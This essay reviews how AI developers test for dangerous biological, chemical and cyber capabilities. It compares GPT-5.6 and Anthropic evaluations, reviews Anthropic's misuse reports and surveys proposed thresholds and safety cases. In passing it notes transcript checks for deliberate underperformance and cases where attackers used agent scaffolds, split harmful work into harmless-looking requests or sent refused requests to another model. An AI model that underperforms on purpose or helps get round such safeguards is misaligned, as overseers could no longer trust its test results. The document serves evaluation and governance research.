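The standard also grades only the reporting, so a company that tested a model without any tools could get full marks if it explained this clearly. Only three criteria concern elicitation, so a report that disclosed nothing about it could still satisfy almost nine-tenths of the list. Companies can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they confirm that an independent body has seen them and include a statement from that body.

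*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. The reports predate STREAM, so any gaps in them reflect the companies' own habits rather than a refusal to follow the standard.

### Two sets of tests against the checklist

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the models Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rated all three High for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity, and none of them Critical. The table compares the system card's biology and cyber tests with the drone tests in Anthropic's research post *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), in which models wrote flight software for simulated drones.

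| Question | GPT-5.6, biology and cyber sections | Anthropic's drone tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Disclosed: the three models, plus early versions of Sol for outside testers | Disclosed: four Claude models and the open-weight Kimi K3 |
| Refusals removed | Partly disclosed: yes for some outside biology tests, but models refused some questions in OpenAI's own | Not disclosed |
| Scaffold and tools | Disclosed for most agent tests | Disclosed: a simulator and basic programming libraries, without internet access |
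| Budget | Partly disclosed: results at several levels of effort, but no amount for the hardest cyber test | Disclosed: 12 or 15 launches per trial |
| Fine-tuning for the task | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Human users | Partly disclosed: a mention of earlier laboratory uplift studies, without results | Not done: the models worked alone |
| Result that would change the verdict | Partly disclosed: a cut-off for each biology test, but no rule for combining them | No verdict to change, because Anthropic set no threshold |

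OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, yet models refused some questions in its 60-question test of tacit knowledge. OpenAI therefore also reported the score with every refusal counted as correct. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, this raised the score from 65% to 83.8%, above the 80% cut-off. This adjustment is cautious, but it gives only an upper bound. SecureBio tested a "railfree" version of Sol, apparently one without refusals, and using that version here would have let OpenAI measure the score directly.

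The four tests behind the High rating in biology gave these results:

| Test | OpenAI's cut-off | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Publishing the cut-offs is an improvement on the gpt-oss release, when OpenAI kept them private. Readers still can't tell whether two passes out of four would have been enough for a High rating.

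The tests also don't measure help to novices, which is what the High threshold describes. To connect the two, OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so a model that troubleshoots like an expert might remove it. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies with people could change the conclusion. Since it treated the models as High anyway, a mistake here would at worst lead to unnecessary safeguards.

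A mistake about the Critical threshold would be more serious. OpenAI concluded that the models were below it after they missed the cut-offs on all three tests of biological design. In one test, the model received 5,000 labelled variants of a viral shell, a graphics processor and web search, then predicted how well another 1,000 variants would package. Sol's predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.529, below the cut-off of 0.600. OpenAI did provide tools, as its definition of Critical requires, but it warns that fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more ability. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much in the biology section, so a reader can't judge whether the models missed the cut-offs by enough to support its conclusion.

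The hardest cyber test comes closest to matching its definition. OpenAI gave Sol a harness that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel and ran it for days against widely used, well-defended software. Sol found flaws and built parts of attacks, but never built a complete, working attack. This is good evidence that the model was below Critical in July. However, OpenAI describes the amount of computation only as "high", so outsiders can't compare it with what a state could afford.

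### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic has clearly reported which versions it tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's description of a check on 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final model and a "helpful-only" version. Another model searched them for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort. Such a check can catch a low score that has little to do with ability, if the grading model detects the signs.

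It has become harder to tell what result would change Anthropic's verdict. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, explains that Anthropic now gives less weight to scores that rule a capability in or out and more to an overall assessment of risk. One reason is that the model reached the top of many tests, and a test that every new model passes can't show whether the next one is more dangerous.

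Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not reach the threshold for novel ones. It also judged that Opus 5 posed no more of this risk than Mythos 5. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 below the threshold for novel weapons too, but found that judgement much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though significant help alone doesn't meet the threshold. If Anthropic underestimated the risk from Mythos 5, the comparison could lead it to underestimate the risk from Opus 5 as well.

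### Whether companies fine-tune before testing

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee's 2025 survey of public reports, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was little public evidence it was doing so. A commenter who had worked on such tests since 2022 was surprised that this kind of fine-tuning was "still not the norm", and said colleagues had agreed at the start that it would come eventually.

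OpenAI's gpt-oss study later that year was a clear improvement, and Meta has since committed to similar training for some models. However, Anthropic has dropped its written rule on fine-tuning.

For closed models, the complaint still seems fair on the public evidence. OpenAI reports no task-specific fine-tuning in the biology or cyber sections of the GPT-5.6 card. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without special training for cyber tasks, so its cyber scores reflect general ability and don't show how much such training could raise them. Either company may have tested fine-tuned versions privately, but outsiders can't take those results into account.

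### The help that recorded misuse shows

Misuse records can show whether testers are imitating the right attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and refers back to an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. Anthropic is the source for every case in this table:

| Case | Main form of help |
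|---|---|
| Suspected state-sponsored campaign reported in November 2025 | A scaffold that carried out attacks autonomously |
| Russian espionage group | Agents that rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Agents that worked in systems the operators often didn't understand |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | An agent framework that let one person attack dozens of organisations |
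| Iranian malware developer | Many small requests that each looked harmless |
| Platform for virologists in regions where Anthropic offers no service | Several models, with requests Claude would refuse going to a competitor's |
| Rocket engineers in northern Yemen | Several copies of Claude with separate roles, for people who already knew the hardware |
| Chinese AI companies | Training their own models on Claude's answers |

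Most of the cyber cases involved scaffolds. Criminals and individuals have since adopted the method used in the November 2025 campaign, partly because anyone can download a public attack framework such as PentAGI. The attacks mostly used familiar techniques, such as logging in with stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software, but agents carried them out faster and against more victims. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took login tokens for more than 40 of its customers' systems in about 34 hours.

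A test that gives one agent one target would miss much of this gain in scale. OpenAI's High threshold covers it, because it includes removing "bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its largest group of recorded cyber cases falls outside its definitions of dangerous capability.

The hacktivist is Anthropic's clearest example of AI closing a skill gap. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for exposing people's private data. But nobody knows how skilled this person was beforehand, so the case shows a large increase in one person's output, not necessarily help to a novice. After studying 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that skill at orchestrating AI, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. If so, a threshold based on the user's education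 may overlook some of the most dangerous users.

The hacktivist also ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, at other customers' expense. Testers who based their budget on what a lone attacker could afford would have set it too low.

All five biology cases involve working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm, and their work could also lead to vaccines or medicines. In one case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the experimental design, for research on poxviruses. In another, a researcher planning bird flu experiments could use only older, weaker models because Anthropic's filters blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged the older models' help to be mainly clerical.

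These cases show demand from trained users, whom many definitions cover only partly. Anthropic's filters largely allowed two projects on toxins because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons. The cases don't show that novices get no help, since Anthropic chose unusual cases and its filters target the requests novices are likely to make.

Anthropic's research supports the earlier finding that training on a frontier model's harmless answers can pass on dangerous abilities, which is relevant to the Chinese companies' copying.

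### Weapons software in tests and in use

Anthropic published its drone tests alongside the threat report, so readers can compare them with real projects. In the test of steering a drone into a vehicle, each model had 12 launches per trial and could rewrite its code after each one:

| Target | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 15% |
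| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| All nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 1.6% |

Anthropic calls these results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet access, no ready-made solutions and no engineer studying the flight data, all of which a real team might have. The rocket engineers in Yemen, for example, adapted an open-source autopilot and had one copy of Claude review the code another had written. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

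The simulations therefore probably underestimate how much a model can help a skilled team with software, but they leave out hardware problems, which can make a team fail even when its software works. The two records are more informative together, but they don't measure uplift, because Anthropic had no comparison team working without the model.

Conventional weapons also fall outside OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds, so a perfect score on the drone tests wouldn't trigger stronger safeguards under either framework. Anthropic responded through its usage policy instead, banning the accounts and adding filters for weapons work.

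### Why the records cannot give a rate

Nobody can use these reports to calculate how often people misuse AI. Anthropic knows only about the cases it detects on its own service, and it states that the ones it publishes aren't typical. The 832 banned accounts could represent about 1,700 misused accounts if Anthropic catches half of them, or about 16,600 if it catches one in twenty. The number of accounts also isn't the number of people, because the account behind the poxvirus application served more than a dozen customers.

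Percentages within the records can also mislead. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the banned accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware. Malware may be easier to detect than other misuse. If 300 of 1,000 misused accounts wrote malware, and Anthropic caught 60% of them but only 10% of the rest, it would ban 180 malware writers and 70 others. Malware writers would then make up 72% of the bans but only 30% of the misused accounts.

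Anthropic's threat team defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift trials measure a similar difference, but a case report covers only what the actor did with AI. The hacktivist got into a third of the tracked targets, and no one can say how many the same person would have got into without AI. Case reports are good evidence of which kinds of help attackers use, and can justify testing for those kinds, but they can't show how much that help increased the harm.

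Fine-tuning of open models is probably missing from the record for a similar reason. Someone who downloads a model and modifies it on their own computers leaves no trace on Anthropic's service. One consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and his co-authors examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen and describe two hypothetical scenarios. These kinds of predictions can help testers choose which attackers to imitate before there is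 a case to study, but they don't give the probability of an attack.

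## Proposed changes to definitions and tests

Published system cards cover scaffolds better than they cover fine-tuning or help to novices. Researchers have proposed new tests and thresholds, and stricter rules of argument, to fill such gaps. Each would count some forms of help that companies now miss, and most would lead companies to treat more models as dangerous.

### Making human uplift a core measure

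Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report uplift as routinely as benchmark scores. Their method compares at least three conditions on the same tasks: people with ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The AI-only condition shows whether people add anything or just pass on the model's answers. They measure this with a second ratio:

Synergy = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

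In the molecular biology part of Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone scored about twice as high as novices using them, a synergy of about 0.5. A trial of people using the models would therefore have understated what an agent could do alone.

This proposal would mainly add help to novices, which many thresholds mention but few companies test directly. The obvious objection is that trials take too long, since developers release new models while a trial is still running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from earlier trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

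Predicted uplift = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each β estimates how much uplift changes when its benchmark score changes. Companies would then run new trials only as spot checks, or when predicted uplift passed a set level. The idea is sensible, but the data needed to fit a reliable formula don't exist yet. The paper's survey found nine public evaluations, four of which give no sample size, and the tasks range from planning a biological attack to solving hacking challenges. Developers would first have to repeat the same trial on several generations of models.

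Vaccaro and colleagues also want regulators to require a review when the uplift ratio exceeds a fixed value. This would give "meaningful uplift" a numerical threshold, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as too imprecise a phrase to enforce consistently. The rule would also need a minimum success rate, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% is a fivefold increase even though success is still rare.

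### Safety margins for later enhancements

How well a safety margin works depends on the forecast behind it. In an invented example, a company believes that a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on a test. It expects better scaffolds and fine-tuning to add 12 points before the next test, so it sets

Trigger = danger level − forecast gain = 60 − 12 = 48%

| Score when tested | Company's response | Actual gain of 12 points | Actual gain of 4 points | Actual gain of 26 points |
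|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | No extra safeguards | 57%, below the danger level | 49%, below the danger level | 71%, dangerous and unprotected |
| 50% | Extra safeguards | 62%, dangerous but protected | 54%, protected unnecessarily | 76%, dangerous but protected |

A forecast that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high, because it leaves a dangerous model without safeguards rather than making the company pay for safeguards it didn't need. The average past gain is therefore a poor choice of margin. Suppose the gains in five earlier periods were 4, 7, 9, 14 and 26 points. A margin equal to their average, 12 points, would have been too small in two of the five periods. A 26-point margin would have covered all five, but it would have lowered the trigger to 34% and flagged many more models.

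A margin can account for fine-tuning and scaffolds that don't exist yet if the forecast includes them. Companies have published little about such forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one framework at only 25% for its treatment of post-training enhancements, and asked for more detail on the enhancements and forecasts behind the framework's "safety buffer".

The danger level can be as uncertain as the gain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that the level at which each capability becomes critical for humans losing control of AI will be difficult to forecast. Gains can also be large and sudden. The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a security benchmark by 66 points, and a margin that large would flag almost any model. These are good reasons to distrust any particular margin, but a company that uses no margin is still forecasting a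 gain of zero.

### Retesting on a schedule and after changes

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin. If enhancements add two points a month, a company that tests every six months needs a margin of 12 points, and one that tests every three months needs six. This works only if the company can still act on a bad result. For a model with published weights, the original margin has to cover every later improvement.

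Testing on a fixed schedule, such as Anthropic's former six-month rule, can miss changes between tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends continued assessment partly because a system may gain new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

Developers can reasonably object that they update products too often to repeat a full evaluation each time. They could instead run a quicker screening test after each update, and a full evaluation only if the score rises by more than a set amount. They should measure that rise from the last full evaluation, because several small gains can add up to a large one. If the limit is five points and each update adds three, no single update exceeds it, but the total rise is six points after the second. The screening test must also let the model use any new tool that the update adds, or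 the score will not change.

### Thresholds for whole systems

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise company thresholds for not specifying whether they concern a model's raw ability or the model together with its surroundings. For instance, a threshold for automated attacks on well-defended targets may not specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert.

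A threshold for a whole system would specify the model, its tools, its users and their access. The AI developer Magic came close in its 2024 policy. Jackson and colleagues report that one of its cyber criteria describes a malicious user with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computation. The model reaches the threshold if this user has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. That chance still needs a number, but testers know what skills, time and computing budget to assume.

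*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that most current thresholds specify what developers should do as capability rises but little about who may obtain the capability. It proposes access tiers that could reuse the existing thresholds and evaluations. For example, a company might give vetted laboratories a model connected to biological design software and give everyone else the model without the software.

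Testing every combination takes a lot of work, since three scaffolds, three kinds of user and four forms of access already make 36 systems. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which concerns giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, recommends using capability level as a stand-in for risk because a full assessment must also consider the cost of adopting the system and the resources of attackers and defenders. Testers can reduce the work by starting with the most capable combination an attacker could realistically assemble. If that stays below the threshold, weaker combinations probably do too.

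With a whole-system threshold, a company could also rate a system as safe because its access controls are good, even if the underlying model is dangerous, and might then neglect the security of the weights. It can avoid this by giving two ratings, one for the fully equipped model without safeguards and another for the system as released. The change would be modest because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before safeguards are applied and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards.

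### Safety cases and later enhancements

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for an argument from inability, which claims that a model can't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. Their template covers cyberattacks and requires the developer to:

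1. List the relevant combinations of attacker, method and target, such as a person without technical training looking for flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for the attack and establish how people at different skill levels perform on them.
3. Choose the forms of test, such as people working with the model or an agent working alone.
4. Show that the model doesn't raise the attacker to the next skill level. For a non-expert, that level is a "cybersecurity apprentice".
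5. Show that the testers got enough out of the model for these results to be reliable.

Goemans and colleagues call for testing indirect uplift with automated tests as well as trials with people, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does more than they could do in a chat window.

Later enhancements could undermine the fifth step, because a team's failure to make the model carry out an attack in March doesn't show that nobody will manage it in December. For the most demanding standard of testing, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Testers could then watch developer forums and public rankings of AI agents for techniques that work on similar models. A low threshold provides some protection if they miss a technique.

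The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. One is that people may keep their improvements secret. Another is that a state may have private records of software flaws and could fine-tune a model on better data than the testers had.

Goemans and colleagues include one protocol for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. The discovery of a new kind of attack triggers both, but a developer could also use them for enhancements. For example, the developer might promise to retest within two weeks if a new public scaffold raises a similar model's score by ten points, and to restrict access until it has the result. The emergency protocol wouldn't work for a model with published weights, so that model's safety case has to cover enhancements much further into the future.

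Safety cases take a lot of work, and a tidy structure can make weak evidence look strong. In the template, each claim is either true or false, although developers would be more confident in some claims than in others. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Goemans and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities to claims might give a more measured picture. Even without probabilities, a written argument, unlike a list of scores, shows an outside reviewer which claim to challenge.

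### More detailed company policies

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing broad capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something more dangerous. A company that found a listed skill would take measures it had specified in advance. It could also commit to stop scaling or deploying the model until a safety case showed that the system was safe, and it would update its policy if the safety case exposed weak safeguards.

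Small skills are easier to test than "meaningful" help, and a shared list would let outsiders compare companies. Pistillo presents the main argument against the list as being that researchers don't understand AI capabilities well enough to write it and that formal standards take too long. An ISO standard usually takes about three years. Pistillo replies that companies could start by working through the Frontier Model Forum on the skills experts already agree on, and leave the formal standard for later.

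It is also doubtful that companies would carry out the safety-case half of the plan. Pistillo cites a forecast that they have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that justify high confidence, and that they probably wouldn't pause without them. The proposed answer is to phase in the commitment, which is realistic but makes it much weaker in the meantime.

The list has another weakness that matters more for uplift. An attack may require a skill that the model itself doesn't need, because a tool, a user or a second model can supply it. For example, a language model that can't design proteins would lack a precursory capability on its own but effectively gain it when connected to a design program. The list would therefore have to apply to the model with its tools. Otherwise the proposal would give earlier warning only about the model alone and would count none of the four forms of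 help.

### Thresholds for probability and size of harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum thresholds for all companies. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

Expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI for each kind of attack and add up the differences. Suppose that without AI there are 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm rises to $60 million. An uplift trial would detect only the doubled success rate, although expected harm has risen sixfold.

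This calculation can account for all four forms of help. A scaffold may increase the number of attempts, and fine-tuning may raise the success rate. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open weights, which anyone can copy and fine-tune.

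The researchers estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause an additional $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. Access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring this below $1 billion. These figures are illustrative because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves. They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI, although about 73% of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biology. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues had avoided numerical risk thresholds because nobody could evaluate them reliably.

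Jackson and colleagues respond to such uncertainty with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors by probabilities and update the result when evidence changes. A very small invented example has two factors, whether an attacker uses a scaffold and whether the attack succeeds. Attacks succeed 10% of the time with a scaffold and 2% without. If 20% of attackers use one, the overall success rate is

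0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If someone publishes a free scaffold and use rises to 70%, the risk more than doubles, to 7.6%, even though the model and its test scores haven't changed. A real network would need many more factors and, for now, a lot of expert guesswork. Such a network is more useful for showing which guesses matter than for deciding whether to release a model.

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their lowest cyber threshold on a test instead of the dollar figures. A model reaches the threshold by completing a full attack on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, within 100 million tokens and with a fixed harness. To guard against a lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition, so the chance of reaching the threshold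 depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of reaching it in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50.

A fixed harness makes companies' results comparable, but it excludes better scaffolds that appear later. Developers could run the fixed test for comparison and a second test with the best scaffold they can build, and add safeguards if either result reaches the threshold.

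### Assessing many models together

Kasirzadeh (2024) warns in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that several models could each be below a risk threshold but exceed it together. One suggested remedy is a simulator that predicts what happens when models interact. Kasirzadeh cautions that its results might not carry over to the real world and that nobody should rely on it alone.

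Assessing models jointly would count indirect uplift more fully than any other proposal, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Companies also rarely have access to each other's unreleased models.

A shared set of tasks would make an easier first check possible. If every company reported its model's success rate on each step of the same project, an outside body could multiply the best rates for each step. In the earlier invented five-step example, this would give the correct joint rate of 33% without anyone running the two models together. The check assumes that the steps are independent and that users know which model to choose for each, and it can't detect models that improve each other's work. Testers could still use a high result to decide which combinations to run. National AI institutes could do the check, since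 Vaccaro and colleagues already want them to combine results from different developers.

### Whether broader definitions would flag nearly every model

If a definition counts every user, tool and later improvement, almost any capable model might meet it. This has already happened with one of Anthropic's thresholds. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave significant help with novel chemical and biological weapons on a literal reading of the threshold. Anthropic thought this reading was a poor match for the risks it cared about and said it would probably revise the wording.

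Suppose 2 of a company's 20 models are dangerous. A narrow test flags one of them and one safe model. A broad test flags both dangerous models but also 14 safe ones, so the company no longer knows where to put its best security staff. If it applies strict filters to all 16, it also blocks a lot of legitimate research. It may eventually start to treat the flag as a formality.

One reply is that a threshold should identify every model that needs safeguards, however many there are. If most leading models can help a novice make a weapon, it is correct to flag most of them. This is a good answer when the evidence of danger is strong, but it doesn't justify a threshold that a model can meet by giving minor help.

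A better approach is to separate the help a test allows from the result it requires. A company can let testers use the best scaffold, a $10,000 fine-tune and a second model, and still require them to complete a difficult project before it calls the model dangerous. The cyber threshold from Anterola and colleagues shows that this can work. It allows an agent harness and 100 million tokens, yet the four older models of the six they compared never completed the attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. The threshold will stop separating models once every new one succeeds, so the researchers also propose higher levels.

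In biology, nobody can safely test the whole path to a weapon, so companies' definitions depend more on words such as "significant". A broad definition is much more likely to flag ordinary models there. Companies could use the broad definition as a screen and reserve the strictest safeguards for models that also do well in laboratory trials or on linked sets of tasks. Models flagged only by the screen would get less strict safeguards while testing continued.

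Comparing each new model with existing ones would also shorten the list, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A company that wants fewer flags should therefore require a more serious result instead of changing the baseline.

The over-inclusion objection is persuasive against vague thresholds but much weaker against thorough tests with a demanding pass mark. Among the proposals, it applies most to margins, since a large enough margin will flag any model. It applies least to retesting, because retesting replaces part of the forecast with a measurement.

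### The proposals and the four forms of help

| Proposal | Fine-tuning | Scaffolds and tools | Help to novices | Indirect uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trials | If participants get a fine-tuned model | If participants get them | Yes, directly | If participants can combine models and tools |
| Safety margins | If the forecast includes it | If the forecast includes them | Only if the forecast covers users' results | Only if the forecast includes other models |
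| Retesting | If testers fine-tune again | Yes, after a new tool or scaffold | Only if people take part again | If a new model or outside tool prompts a test |
| Whole-system thresholds | If users' access allows it | Yes | Yes | Tools, and other models if the definition names them |
| Safety cases (cyber template) | Yes, for skilled attackers | Yes | Yes | Partly, through tests of agents |
| Precursory capabilities | Not by themselves | Only if the list applies to the model with its tools | Not by themselves | Not by themselves |
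| Expected-harm thresholds | Yes, through success rates and release conditions | Yes, through attempts and success rates | Yes, through attempts and success rates | If the risk model includes it |
| Common cyber test | Not required | One fixed harness | No | No |
| Joint assessment of models | If testers include modified models | If testers include them | Only if people take part | Yes, directly |
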